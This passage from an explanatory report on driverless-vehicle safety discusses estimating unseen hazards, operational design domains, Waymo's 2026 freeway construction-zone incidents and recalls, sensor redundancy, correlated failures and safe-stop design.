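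Developers can reduce the test distance by estimating separately how often a situation occurs and how often the vehicle fails in it, an approach that Betschinske and colleagues also examine. Suppose officers direct a robotaxi by hand once every 10,000 miles on average, and a developer stages 3,000 realistic encounters without a failure. By the same rule, the failure rate is at most about one in 1,000 encounters, or one failure every 10 million miles. Showing this through ordinary driving would take 30 million miles. The result depends on how well the staged encounters represent real ones and how accurately the developer knows how often real ones occur. The approach also works only for triggering conditions that someone has already identified.

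Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of reducing road testing, including simulation and scenario tests, and concluded that none could replace it entirely. They describe their ratings as subjective, and the supplier Continental funded the work. Werling and colleagues caution against the opposite extreme, calling it an "approval trap" to build a vehicle first and then rely on road miles alone to prove it safe.

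### How many surprises remain

*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking how often surprises arrive. If developers are really looking for surprises and find few, they can expect few in the near future.

The Good–Turing estimate makes this idea precise. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on the German Enigma code in the Second World War, according to the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). Suppose, again as an illustration, that a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters and engineers have sorted them into types. Exactly 120 encounters are of a type that appears only once in the log. The estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is:

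120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

To see why this works, imagine removing one encounter from the log at random. Its type will be missing from the rest of the log only if it appeared once, and the chance of picking such an encounter is 120 in 10,000. The next real encounter has about the same chance of being of a new type, so if the fleet has 500 unusual encounters a day, engineers should expect about six to be of new types.

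*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the estimate's average squared error in the least favourable case as roughly 0.61 to 0.62 divided by the number of samples. For 10,000 encounters, that is a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is large compared with an estimate of 1.2%. The error would normally be much smaller when so few types appear only once.

Deciding how finely to sort the encounters is a bigger problem. The collision in May would not count as new if "officer directing traffic" is one type, but it might if "officer hidden by crossing traffic" is a separate type. Finer categories usually produce more types that appear only once, which raises the estimate, so a developer could make the fleet look better prepared by merging categories. The estimate also depends on the log containing the surprises, and a car that misunderstands a situation without braking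 hard or asking for help may never record it as unusual.

A type can also be familiar but have too few examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to conditions that a learning system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times. This helps with driving because two recordings of a rolling roadblock are hardly enough to train or test a car's response. Neither measure accounts for how dangerous a situation is, so the 1.2% might consist entirely of harmless oddities, such as unusual parade floats, or might include deadly situations.

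The estimate also does not measure how much work remains. Imagine two cities in which 1% of trips involve a surprise that the car cannot handle. In one, the surprises come from ten types, each occurring on one trip in 1,000. In the other, they come from 10,000 types, each occurring on one trip in a million. Fixing ten types eliminates the problem in the first city but leaves 99.9% of it in the second. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that surprises on real roads may follow the second pattern, known as a heavy tail. If they do, a developer who only drives the car and fixes failures as they occur might never make it safe enough.

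### When the world changes

Both calculations assume that future driving will resemble past driving. *NOVA* (2026) formally states that the Good–Turing estimate requires independent samples from the same distribution. Encounters in a fleet's log often come in clusters, since one burst water main can affect twenty cars in an afternoon. The distribution also shifts as the seasons change, new kinds of vehicle appear, and people learn how robotaxis behave.

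Expansion changes it faster. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept meeting situations they weren't programmed to handle. A combined log can hide this effect. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 encounters in the example come from a city where the fleet has driven for years, and 1,000 come from a new one. If 90 of the 120 types that appear once come from the new city, the estimated chance of a new type is about 0.3% per encounter in the old city and 9% in the new one. The combined estimate of 1.2% is too high for the old city and too low for the new one. Separate logs for each city and season would show the difference, but each log would be smaller and its estimate less certain.

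## Limiting where and when the vehicle drives

A developer who cannot prepare a vehicle for every road can limit which roads it uses. A robotaxi that stays in a few dry suburbs will never encounter a snowplough, so its developer does not need to write requirements for handling one. These limits define the vehicle's operational design domain.

### What a smaller domain saves

Burton and colleagues describe the usual restrictions. Developers keep Level 3 systems to certain stretches of motorway in limited weather, and may also prevent them from overtaking. They keep Level 4 vehicles to parts of a city for which they have highly detailed maps and validation data. Either way, the vehicle mostly faces situations whose risks the engineers already understand.

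Limiting the domain can greatly reduce the number of scenarios to test, because each condition multiplies the number of combinations. In the earlier example, ten conditions with five possible values each would take one computer almost 19 years. If the domain rules out two values of each condition, such as snow and fog for the weather, 59,049 scenarios remain and the computer finishes in 41 days. Test drives also become more relevant, because the developer can test on the streets the vehicle will use.

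The price is a less useful service. A passenger whose destination lies two streets outside the boundary has to walk or call another taxi.

A vehicle may still encounter conditions that its developer has excluded. A developer who excludes snow no longer has to specify how the vehicle drives in it, but must still specify how the vehicle detects snow and what it does next. This is usually easier, but for some conditions it is hardly easier. For example, most of the difficulty in driving past a closed lane correctly is recognising that the lane is closed.

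### Drawing the boundary

Developers first need a vocabulary for describing the domain. The international standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, sorts the domain's attributes into scenery (such as road types, junctions and roadworks), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic). The public often sees only a map. A document from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) contains one for Waymo in Northern California, with lighter shading for the area that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added on 21 November 2025.

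Suppose a developer wants to keep a robotaxi off freeways in heavy rain. The developer has to define "heavy" as a number, say 10 millimetres an hour, and then determine whether the vehicle can measure it. A limit has no effect unless the vehicle, or someone monitoring conditions for it, can tell when it has been reached. A forecast gives an average over a wide area, and a windscreen sensor registers drops but may not measure rainfall accurately. It may be better to base the limit on how the rain affects the vehicle, for example by requiring that its sensors can still detect a stationary object at a stated distance.

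The vehicle also has to detect that it is approaching a limit early enough to respond. If freeway exits are 3 kilometres apart and the robotaxi travels at 30 metres per second, it may need 100 seconds to reach the next one. If the rainfall rate can rise by 2 millimetres an hour each minute, the robotaxi has to start leaving at about 6.7 millimetres an hour to be off the freeway before the rate reaches the limit of 10. The domain it can use is therefore smaller than the one in the specification. If the developer doesn't allow for this margin, the vehicle could still be on the freeway when the rain exceeds the limit.

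The last decision is what the vehicle does as it approaches the limit. It could finish the trip on city streets, slow down, or wait for the shower to pass before setting off. If it can't do any of these, it has to seek a minimal risk condition.

### A vehicle that can do less than usual

A developer defines the domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive, for a vehicle that is working properly. When a sensor is dirty or broken, the vehicle can still drive safely in some of those conditions, and engineers call this smaller set a restricted domain. It gives the developer an option between letting the vehicle carry on as normal and making it stop at once.

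The distance at which a car can detect debris limits how fast it can drive, and therefore where. A car that takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 60 metres to stop from 72 km/h, and about 120 metres from 105 km/h, roughly the 65 mph limit on many American freeways. If the car normally detects debris at 150 metres, it can drive at either speed. If mud on a sensor cuts that to 60 metres, its restricted domain includes streets where it can drive at 72 km/h or less, but not the freeway.

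If mud reduces a sensor's range while a robotaxi is parked at its depot, the car can take shorter trips until someone cleans the sensor. If this happens on the freeway, the car is immediately outside its restricted domain. Slowing to 72 km/h would let it stop for debris but would obstruct the traffic behind it, so the developer has to decide how slowly it may drive to the next exit. These restrictions work only if the car can measure how much range it has lost. If a sensor misses distant objects without reporting a fault, the car will stay in a domain it can no longer handle.

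### Conditions that appear inside the boundary

A map boundary is easy to enforce because the route-planning software can leave out every road beyond it. The vehicle only has to determine its location, not recognise anything around it. But many conditions a developer would like to exclude have no fixed location.

| Limit | How the vehicle could know | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Stay off freeways | Map and position | Police may direct it onto one |
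| Stay out of heavy rain | Forecasts, sensors | Showers can be very local |
| Stay off flooded streets | Sensors, records of where water collects | The depth is hard to judge |
| Stay out of roadworks | Notices of planned works, signs, cones | Crews start early or move the cones |
| Stay behind a police traffic break (a rolling roadblock) | Understanding what the patrol cars are doing | No notice and no fixed place |

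California has tried to turn some of these conditions into map boundaries. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, local emergency officials may send manufacturers a temporary "do not enter" zone. Vehicles inside it must leave, and no others may enter until the incident is over. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that manufacturers have two minutes to direct their fleets away.

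Drawing a zone around an incident should work well for a burning building, which stays where it is, but poorly for a traffic break. Police weaving across a freeway at 30 mph travel a mile in two minutes, so a zone drawn around them would be out of date before the fleet received it. The officers at the scene would also have to find time to request one.

Boundaries can conflict with instructions. Hogan asks what happens if police divert a robotaxi onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. A human driver would obey the officer, but a robotaxi that treats its boundary as absolute would stop at the ramp and block the traffic behind it. Designers therefore have to specify whether the officer's instruction or the boundary takes priority.

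### Waymo's freeway closures in April and May

Waymo's experience on American freeways in 2026 shows how hard it can be to keep vehicles out of a hazard, such as a construction zone, that appears within their operating domain. The company began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, then added Miami in May and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

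In the first recorded cases, Waymo's robotaxis drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The incidents are described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. The form describes the works as "pre-planned", so somebody knew where and when the ramps would close. Better notice of closures might have kept the cars away even if they could not read the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures and its response to them.

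On 18 May, seven robotaxis entered freeway lanes under construction in the Bay Area by driving between the cones. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade describes a ride that month from San Mateo to San Francisco. He said the car sped up as the lanes merged, with construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased it until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. The recall form also describes the cars as driving "at speed", which supports Slade's account, although a frightened passenger may misjudge speed.

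The next day, Waymo again restricted freeway driving, pausing it in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026). On 8 June the company's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. A recall of this kind does not take cars off the road. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* explains that Waymo treats the recall as notice that it intends to fix the software.

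Waymo's fix included new software meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. The software also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Waymo also changed how it identified planned roadworks and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone.

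By 29 June, every driverless vehicle in the fleet had the new software. According to the form, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. Waymo may have resumed freeway driving some weeks before it offered freeway rides widely.

### The second ban

The robotaxis started entering closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three robotaxis drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

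The next day, a robotaxi on Interstate 280 in San Francisco caught up with a California Highway Patrol traffic break, which police use to clear a stretch of road for people removing debris or dealing with a crash. The robotaxi tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it there, according to Rivers. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

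Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more of its vehicles entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes both facts from the recall notice Waymo later filed.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any freeway in the state, calling these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited the cars' repeated entries into construction zones, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Its spokesperson told KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the latest incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The DMV will lift the ban only once Waymo has shown that the cars can recognise and safely handle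 roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations "within their operational design domain".

The DMV treats roadworks and emergency vehicles as part of the domain that the cars have to handle, so Waymo could not satisfy the DMV by excluding construction zones in its specification.

Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere else on the same day. It went back to using backup drivers on these roads, where the specification had proved inadequate. The company told the Associated Press that it was continuing to test there with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

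Two recalls followed, which Waymo filed on 19 November and announced the next day. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. It followed the collision on 8 May, in which a car moved off after losing sight of the officer. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September. The other recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo still had no final remedy for it on 30 November, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

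### Waymo's defence

Waymo replied that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and that its cars continued to operate safely on surface streets, where they make more than half a million trips a week. It also called the encounters "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's report. The company cites figures showing that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

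Those figures are compatible with the DMV's decision. A fleet can crash much less than people do overall and still have one recurring fault that endangers a particular group but barely changes the average over all trips. Here that group is road workers, who are on foot in a lane they believe to be empty of traffic.

None of the 11 entries in October and November led to a collision, but 11 entries are too few to rule out a high collision rate. Even if 24% of entries led to a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. That calculation also assumes the entries were independent, and they weren't, since cars followed one another into the same closure. It is also hard to defend calling the fault "isolated", because it reappeared after corrective measures in April, a recall in June and an update on 6 November.

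The June form does not include the number of construction zones that Waymo's cars passed correctly, so nobody can calculate the failure rate from it. The rate could be very low, but the DMV would still have reason to act because the cars kept failing after each fix.

### Recognition, priorities and missing requirements

According to the June form, the cars entered construction zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because they did not recognise the zone, or both. The two faults need different repairs.

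According to the form, the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the ramp-closure signs, so a requirement to stay out of closed ramps would have made no difference.

With a fault of priorities, by contrast, the car may detect the closure and enter anyway. Suppose a lorry drifts towards a robotaxi that is driving beside a row of cones, and the closed lane looks empty. If the planner gives more weight to avoiding the lorry than to staying out of closed lanes, the car will steer between the cones. This is only one possible explanation for what happened in May, because the form doesn't list the hazards the cars were avoiding.

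Reversing the order would not solve the problem, because a car that never enters a closed lane would be hit by the lorry even when nobody is working beyond the cones. Most people would probably want the car to move over if the lane was clear and to brake hard if there were workers in it. At freeway speed the car may be unable to see far enough to tell, so the developer has to decide what it should assume. Treating every closed lane as occupied seems safer, though it will sometimes cause a crash that moving into an empty lane could have prevented.

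The specification itself may also have had a gap. Waymo's remedy made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, as a human driver would without waiting to be sure. If the earlier software had no such response, its specification covered recognised construction zones but not suspected ones. The form does not establish this, and Waymo may only have strengthened an existing response. Either way, the requirement is useful because it does not depend on recognising the zone with certainty.

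The remedy for emergency vehicles was narrower. According to the form, the improved response applies when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The traffic break on I-280 was a police manoeuvre in moving freeway traffic, so the improvement may not have applied. The car very likely detected the patrol cars, since it tried to get past them, but it did not recognise that a patrol car weaving across the lanes with its lights on means "stay behind me". Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, makes a similar point in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Riggs considers automated vehicles safer than human drivers, and thinks they can identify everything on the road but often fail to understand the context.

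Wilkins links to the recall notice for November's closed lanes and quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" them. This wording omits the conflict with other hazards. The June update may have corrected the priorities without fixing the recognition problem, but a short phrase is weak evidence for that.

California's ban worked around all of these faults. Waymo's cars could not reliably tell which lanes were closed, so the DMV replaced the limit on closed lanes with a ban on all freeways, which the cars can always look up. The ban excludes far more than it needs to, because nearly all freeway driving takes place in open lanes. Koopman told The New York Times, in remarks that WFTV repeats, that Waymo's greatest loss would be airport trips, which he called a huge fraction of the value it could unlock. City streets also have cones and traffic officers, so the cars probably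 still have the same problem there, though at lower speeds.

### The pause over flooded streets

Waymo had used the same kind of limit for floodwater in the spring. On 20 April, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio detected floodwater but did not stop for it, and the flood swept it away, Engadget reports.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), while Waymo worked on a final remedy, it used weather controls and map changes from 20 April to keep its cars out of conditions where they were more likely to meet floodwater on faster roads. Such a limit is meant to keep cars away from floodwater so that they don't have to judge it correctly, but it depends on predicting which roads will flood. About a month later, Waymo suspended its whole service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, which SFist attributes to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded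 areas.

Forecasters can give a city some warning of heavy rain, and road agencies schedule many closures in advance. With that warning, a developer willing to lose the trips can keep its cars away, so they do not have to recognise the rain or the closure. Nobody announces a traffic break beforehand, so a developer can avoid one only by excluding every road where police might run one.

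## Adding redundancy and independent checks

A driverless vehicle's camera, computer or brake circuit will sometimes fail while the vehicle is moving, however small its operational design domain. Developers duplicate such parts and add checks between them so that a single fault or perception error does not cause a crash.

### Why the vehicle cannot just switch off

Some control systems can respond to a problem by stopping everything. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a Swedish railway system that ran two programs side by side and turned the signals red if their results differed. That works because a train waiting at a red signal is safe, but if a driverless car's only computer shuts down at 100 km/h, nothing is left to steer it.

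A driverless vehicle has to be fail-operational, which *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) defines as continuing to operate safely for a certain time after a component fails. That time needs to be long enough for the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition. Suppose each of a vehicle's two computers fails once in 10,000 hours, and the vehicle needs five minutes to get off a motorway. If one computer fails, the chance that the other fails during those five minutes is about 1 in 120,000.

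The backup also has to take over quickly. If it needs a second to start, a car travelling at 30 metres per second will cover 30 metres without control. A backup that runs all the time can take over almost at once.

Brakes and steering need a second set of motors or valves, because there is no driver to press the pedal or turn the wheel if the first set fails. Each set needs its own controller and power supply, or one fault, such as a flat battery, could disable both. Enough sensing must also keep working after a failure for the vehicle to find a place to stop.

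Extra parts also mean more faults. If each computer fails once every 10,000 hours on average, a car with two computers has a failure every 5,000 hours. If it pulls off the road after each failure, it stops twice as often as a car with one computer. Most people would accept more stops in exchange for fewer crashes, but the car still needs a safe place to stop each time.

### What Waymo fits

On its website, Waymo lists the backups in its vehicles:

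| Part | Backup | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Second computer that is always running | Bring the car to a safe stop if the first fails |
| Steering | Second motor with separate controllers and power | Keep steering |
| Braking | Full second braking system | Stop the car |
| Power | Independent sources for each critical driving system | Keep going through a power failure |
| Motion sensing | Two units that check each other | Either can take over from the other |
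| Collision avoidance | Separate systems covering the road ahead and behind | Slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond |

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes a more capable computing arrangement, comparing the computers to "two independent engines" that normally share the work, with one taking over if the other has a fault. The company gives no failure rates for any of these parts, so its documents are good evidence of what it has duplicated but not of how well the duplicates work.

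### Different kinds of sensor

A second camera helps if the first one breaks, but low sun can dazzle both. Developers therefore combine sensors that work in different ways. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar captures the shape of the surroundings by measuring distances with laser pulses. Cameras can read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

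These differences also limit the redundancy. Neither lidar nor radar can replace the camera for reading the colour of a traffic light.

When sensors disagree about an object, the developer needs a rule for whether to brake. Suppose each of three channels misses a real pedestrian once in 1,000 opportunities and detects a non-existent one equally often. If the errors are independent, the choice of rule has these effects:

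| Brake if | Missed pedestrians | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Any channel detects a pedestrian | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 334 |
| At least two do | 1 in 334,000 | 1 in 334,000 |
| All three do | 1 in 334 | 1 in 1 billion |

Werling and colleagues use the two-out-of-three rule in a simplified version of BMW's Level 3 design. Camera, lidar and radar form three channels, each with its own software trained on separate data. Each channel can request emergency braking, and the car brakes if at least two do. In an illustrative test of 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, one channel misses none, another misses one and the third misses two. Werling and colleagues estimate that, if the channels fail independently, the combined system would fail about once in 90,000 encounters. Testing the combined system as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

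The cost of redundancy includes the sensors, the computing power and the work of keeping everything clean and aligned. Under ISO 26262, developers can save money by building each redundant channel less rigorously only if each could meet the safety requirement alone. Werling and colleagues conclude that channels with such uncertain perception do not qualify.

### Plausibility checks and signals from the road

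A plausibility check compares a result with something else that should also be true. For example, if a camera detects a van, the lidar should measure a distance to it. Such a check can catch a phantom object or a badly misaligned sensor, and if the vehicle already has the sensors, it mostly requires extra computing time.

Comparing two channels can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, 2020) describes a converted golf cart that measured distance with both lidar and a stereo camera. Two channels cannot form a majority, so the project trusted the lidar more and used the camera to check it.

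Sensor readings can also differ by amounts too small to matter. For example, a camera might place a pedestrian 40 centimetres to the left of where the lidar does. *The Safety Shell* (2023) identifies this as the main drawback of one design that compares different perception channels, because many insignificant differences can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle. A wider tolerance would prevent some of these stops but let more real errors through.

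Burton and colleagues mention plans for traffic lights to transmit their status, which would give the car a second way to determine the colour when the sun is behind the lamp. A city would have to install and maintain the transmitters, and the car would still need to handle junctions without them. If a message arrived late, a car that stops whenever its sources disagree would stop at a green light. The transmitted status also would not show that a police officer was overriding the lights.

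### A simpler program that can veto the planner

Sensor redundancy does not help if the planner chooses a bad path through a correctly perceived scene. Developers can add a separate program, called a checker, that tests each proposed path against fixed limits, such as the safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), and can reject it. Waymo uses a layer of this kind to check every path against physical limits and traffic law.

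*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a fallback layer that replaced unsafe paths from a learned planner. In simulation, it reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%. It also increased passive behaviour by 29.5%, because the car drove more conservatively. This trade-off is good if the car only waits briefly, but less so if it blocks a junction.

A checker is easiest to verify when it is simple. In the design Werling and colleagues describe, the emergency checks ignore comfort and act only if the normal driving software does not respond sufficiently. Waymo's checking layer is itself based on AI, which may let it judge more complicated situations but makes it harder to verify.

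Some situations are too complex for a fast checker to handle. Waymo uses models that process images and language to interpret an officer's hand signals. It considers these models too slow for real-time control, so they give hints to the driving software instead.

### How often a run-time monitor is wrong

Another kind of checker estimates whether the perception software is currently making a mistake. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes one for a lidar-based detector. The monitor uses the detector's internal activity over four successive frames to estimate whether the detector has missed any road users within a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead.

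The researchers tested the monitor on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The detector had missed something in 918 of them. When they set the monitor to catch 95% of those 918 frames, it also raised a false alarm on about 76% of the others. That is about 3,900 false alarms in 50 minutes of driving, or more than one a second. When they set it to catch only half of the 918, the false-alarm rate fell to 24%.

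A car that braked at every alarm would barely move. Using several frames helped, since a comparable single-frame monitor had a false-alarm rate of 82% at the stricter setting. The test was also demanding in one respect, because it counted every missed road user in the corridor, even those the car was in no danger of hitting. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

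### When channels fail together

The case for redundancy depends heavily on how often channels fail at the same time. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an object once in 10,000 encounters. If their misses are independent, they miss the same object once in 100 million encounters:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as spray from a lorry. Both then miss the object for this reason alone about once in a million encounters:

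1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The remaining misses coincide by chance about once in 100 million encounters, which adds little to the total. An overlap of 1% therefore makes joint misses about a hundred times as frequent.

Improving the sensors may not help much, because spray can blind both channels at once. Even if engineers made misses from every other cause ten times rarer, the rate at which both channels miss together would still be about one in a million. Adding a third channel that spray also blinds would make no difference. A wiper or a cleaning jet might help more than another sensor.

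Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how strongly the errors of image-recognition networks coincide. Even when the networks differed in their training data, structure and starting values, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. For two channels with the same miss rate p and a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is:

p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

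This gives the one-in-a-million figure above at a correlation of 0.01, but about one in 17,000 at 0.60, where the second channel would catch only 40% of the first one's misses.

The figure of 0.60 comes from networks that all classified the same small pictures from academic collections, so it is not an estimate for a real car. Gottschalk and colleagues also imitated different sensors by giving networks different views of three-dimensional digits. This lowered the correlation, but not enough to reduce testing as much as independent channels would allow.

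Shared causes of failure can be hard to find in advance. Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In a car, rain can degrade several sensors and make the road slippery, so the car detects obstacles later when it needs more distance to stop. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort sensor faults by cause, including hardware, weather, calibration, software and combinations of these. They released a toolkit with 94 ways to add such faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data. Public datasets of difficult driving conditions mostly cover weather, so outsiders have little data for estimating how often the other causes affect several sensors at once.

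A software update can also create an overlap between the failures of two systems. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer networks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But the retrained network misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items that it had previously got right. If an update made a camera network start failing in cases where the lidar also fails, the car could become less safe even though the camera's average accuracy improved. Bloomfield and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it on a vehicle.

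### Agreeing on the wrong action

Redundancy protects against broken parts and mistaken perception, but channels built to the same incomplete requirement will produce the same wrong action. In May, crossing traffic at an intersection hid a police officer from a Waymo robotaxi. If three channels had monitored the scene, and the specification had allowed the car to go once no officer was visible, all three would have correctly detected no visible officer and voted to go.

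This limit matters because, as Werling and colleagues note, a significant share of software faults come from poor or incorrect specifications, not from programming errors. A checker can catch an omission only if it has a rule that the planner lacks and recognises when that rule applies. Waymo described its checking layer in August 2026, and its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in October and November. If the checker relies on the same perception as the planner, both will treat an unrecognised closure as open road. The public accounts do not establish whether this happened in Waymo's case.

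### Whether independent teams would notice what is missing

A developer could reply that separate teams think of different things, so their programs would disagree wherever the specification is incomplete. The best-known evidence on independently written software comes from Knight and Leveson, who gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for an anti-missile program and told them not to discuss it. They then ran each student's program on a million random tests.

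Most of the programs were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two of them failed on the same input in 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed together. Programmers working separately had made the same mistakes. For example, three points can form a straight line in two ways, and some programmers had overlooked the same one. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

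Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents from five systems. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Voting still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 times per million tests, while groups of three that decided by majority failed an average of 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. But about a third of the groups failed, and those averaged about 416 failures, close to the worst group's 419. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the faults found in only one program but left a shared one. The most common shared mistake was to calculate the circle passing through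 three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

Neither experiment could have detected a missing requirement, because the researchers identified failures by comparing each program with a reference program written to the same specification. If the specification had omitted a launch condition, the reference program would probably have omitted it too, and the tests would not have revealed the omission.

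The experiments offer some support for using several teams to find unclear requirements. Knight and Leveson's students sent in questions, and whenever one exposed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer. Ron and colleagues traced some disagreements to an ambiguity about how to measure an angle. A robotaxi developer could likewise have several agents program the same requirement, then rewrite any sentence the agents interpret differently. This would not help with rolling roadblocks if the requirements never mention them.

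An independent rule checker is more likely to catch errors the driving system misses if its developers draw on sources the system's designers did not use, such as fire crews' accounts of cars parking on hoses. The checker can also run outside the vehicle. Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to look for undesirable driving in recordings and simulations, where a false alarm takes some of an engineer's time but does not stop a car in traffic.

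Developers can also duplicate the specification. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which developers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language, compared them mathematically and corrected the faults they found before anyone wrote the software. In another project, one person wrote all three specifications, so they differed only in language. Comparing specifications reveals a missing rule only if at least one of them contains it.

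## Bringing the vehicle to a safe stop

Duplicate brakes and steering can keep a driverless vehicle under control after a fault, but only for a while. Developers still have to specify when the vehicle should end a trip early, where it should stop and how it gets moving again. A stopping rule that works well when a camera is dirty can cause serious harm after a collision.

### From the first sign of trouble to a standstill

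A stop has five steps:

1. The vehicle detects that it cannot continue the trip.
2. It chooses a stopping place.
3. It carries out the minimal risk manoeuvre.
4. It warns its passengers and other road users.
5. It leaves the stop, under its own power or behind a tow truck.

Detection is hard to specify because so many things can end a trip. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) list 27 reasons for a privately owned car to stop, and do not claim the list is complete. Seventeen can arise inside the operational design domain, including a crash, a lost radio link, flash ice and a passenger who grabs the controls. Four concern the edge of the domain. The other six cover things the designers did not take into account, such as combinations of events that nobody imagined. The vehicle may still detect the effects of these, such as a wheel that slips for no obvious reason.

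ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of the ISO 23793 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres, does not cover what triggers a manoeuvre because the industry has not agreed how to classify the triggers. The European Commission requires the vehicle to perform one when it reaches the boundary of its operational design domain, when a failure prevents it from driving, and after a crash. Passengers must also be able to request one.

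Under the ISO standard, a vehicle is still driving normally if it pauses because conditions have changed but remains within its domain. This matters because a vehicle that has started a minimal risk manoeuvre cannot return to normal driving automatically.

### In the lane, on the shoulder or off the road

| Stopping place | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| In the lane | Short manoeuvre, no lane change | Traffic arrives from behind, and the vehicle blocks everyone, including ambulances |
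| On the shoulder | Out of the main flow of traffic | The vehicle may have to change lanes with faulty sensors, and the shoulder may be narrow or missing |
| Off the road, such as in a car park | Clear of moving traffic | The longest drive with the fault |

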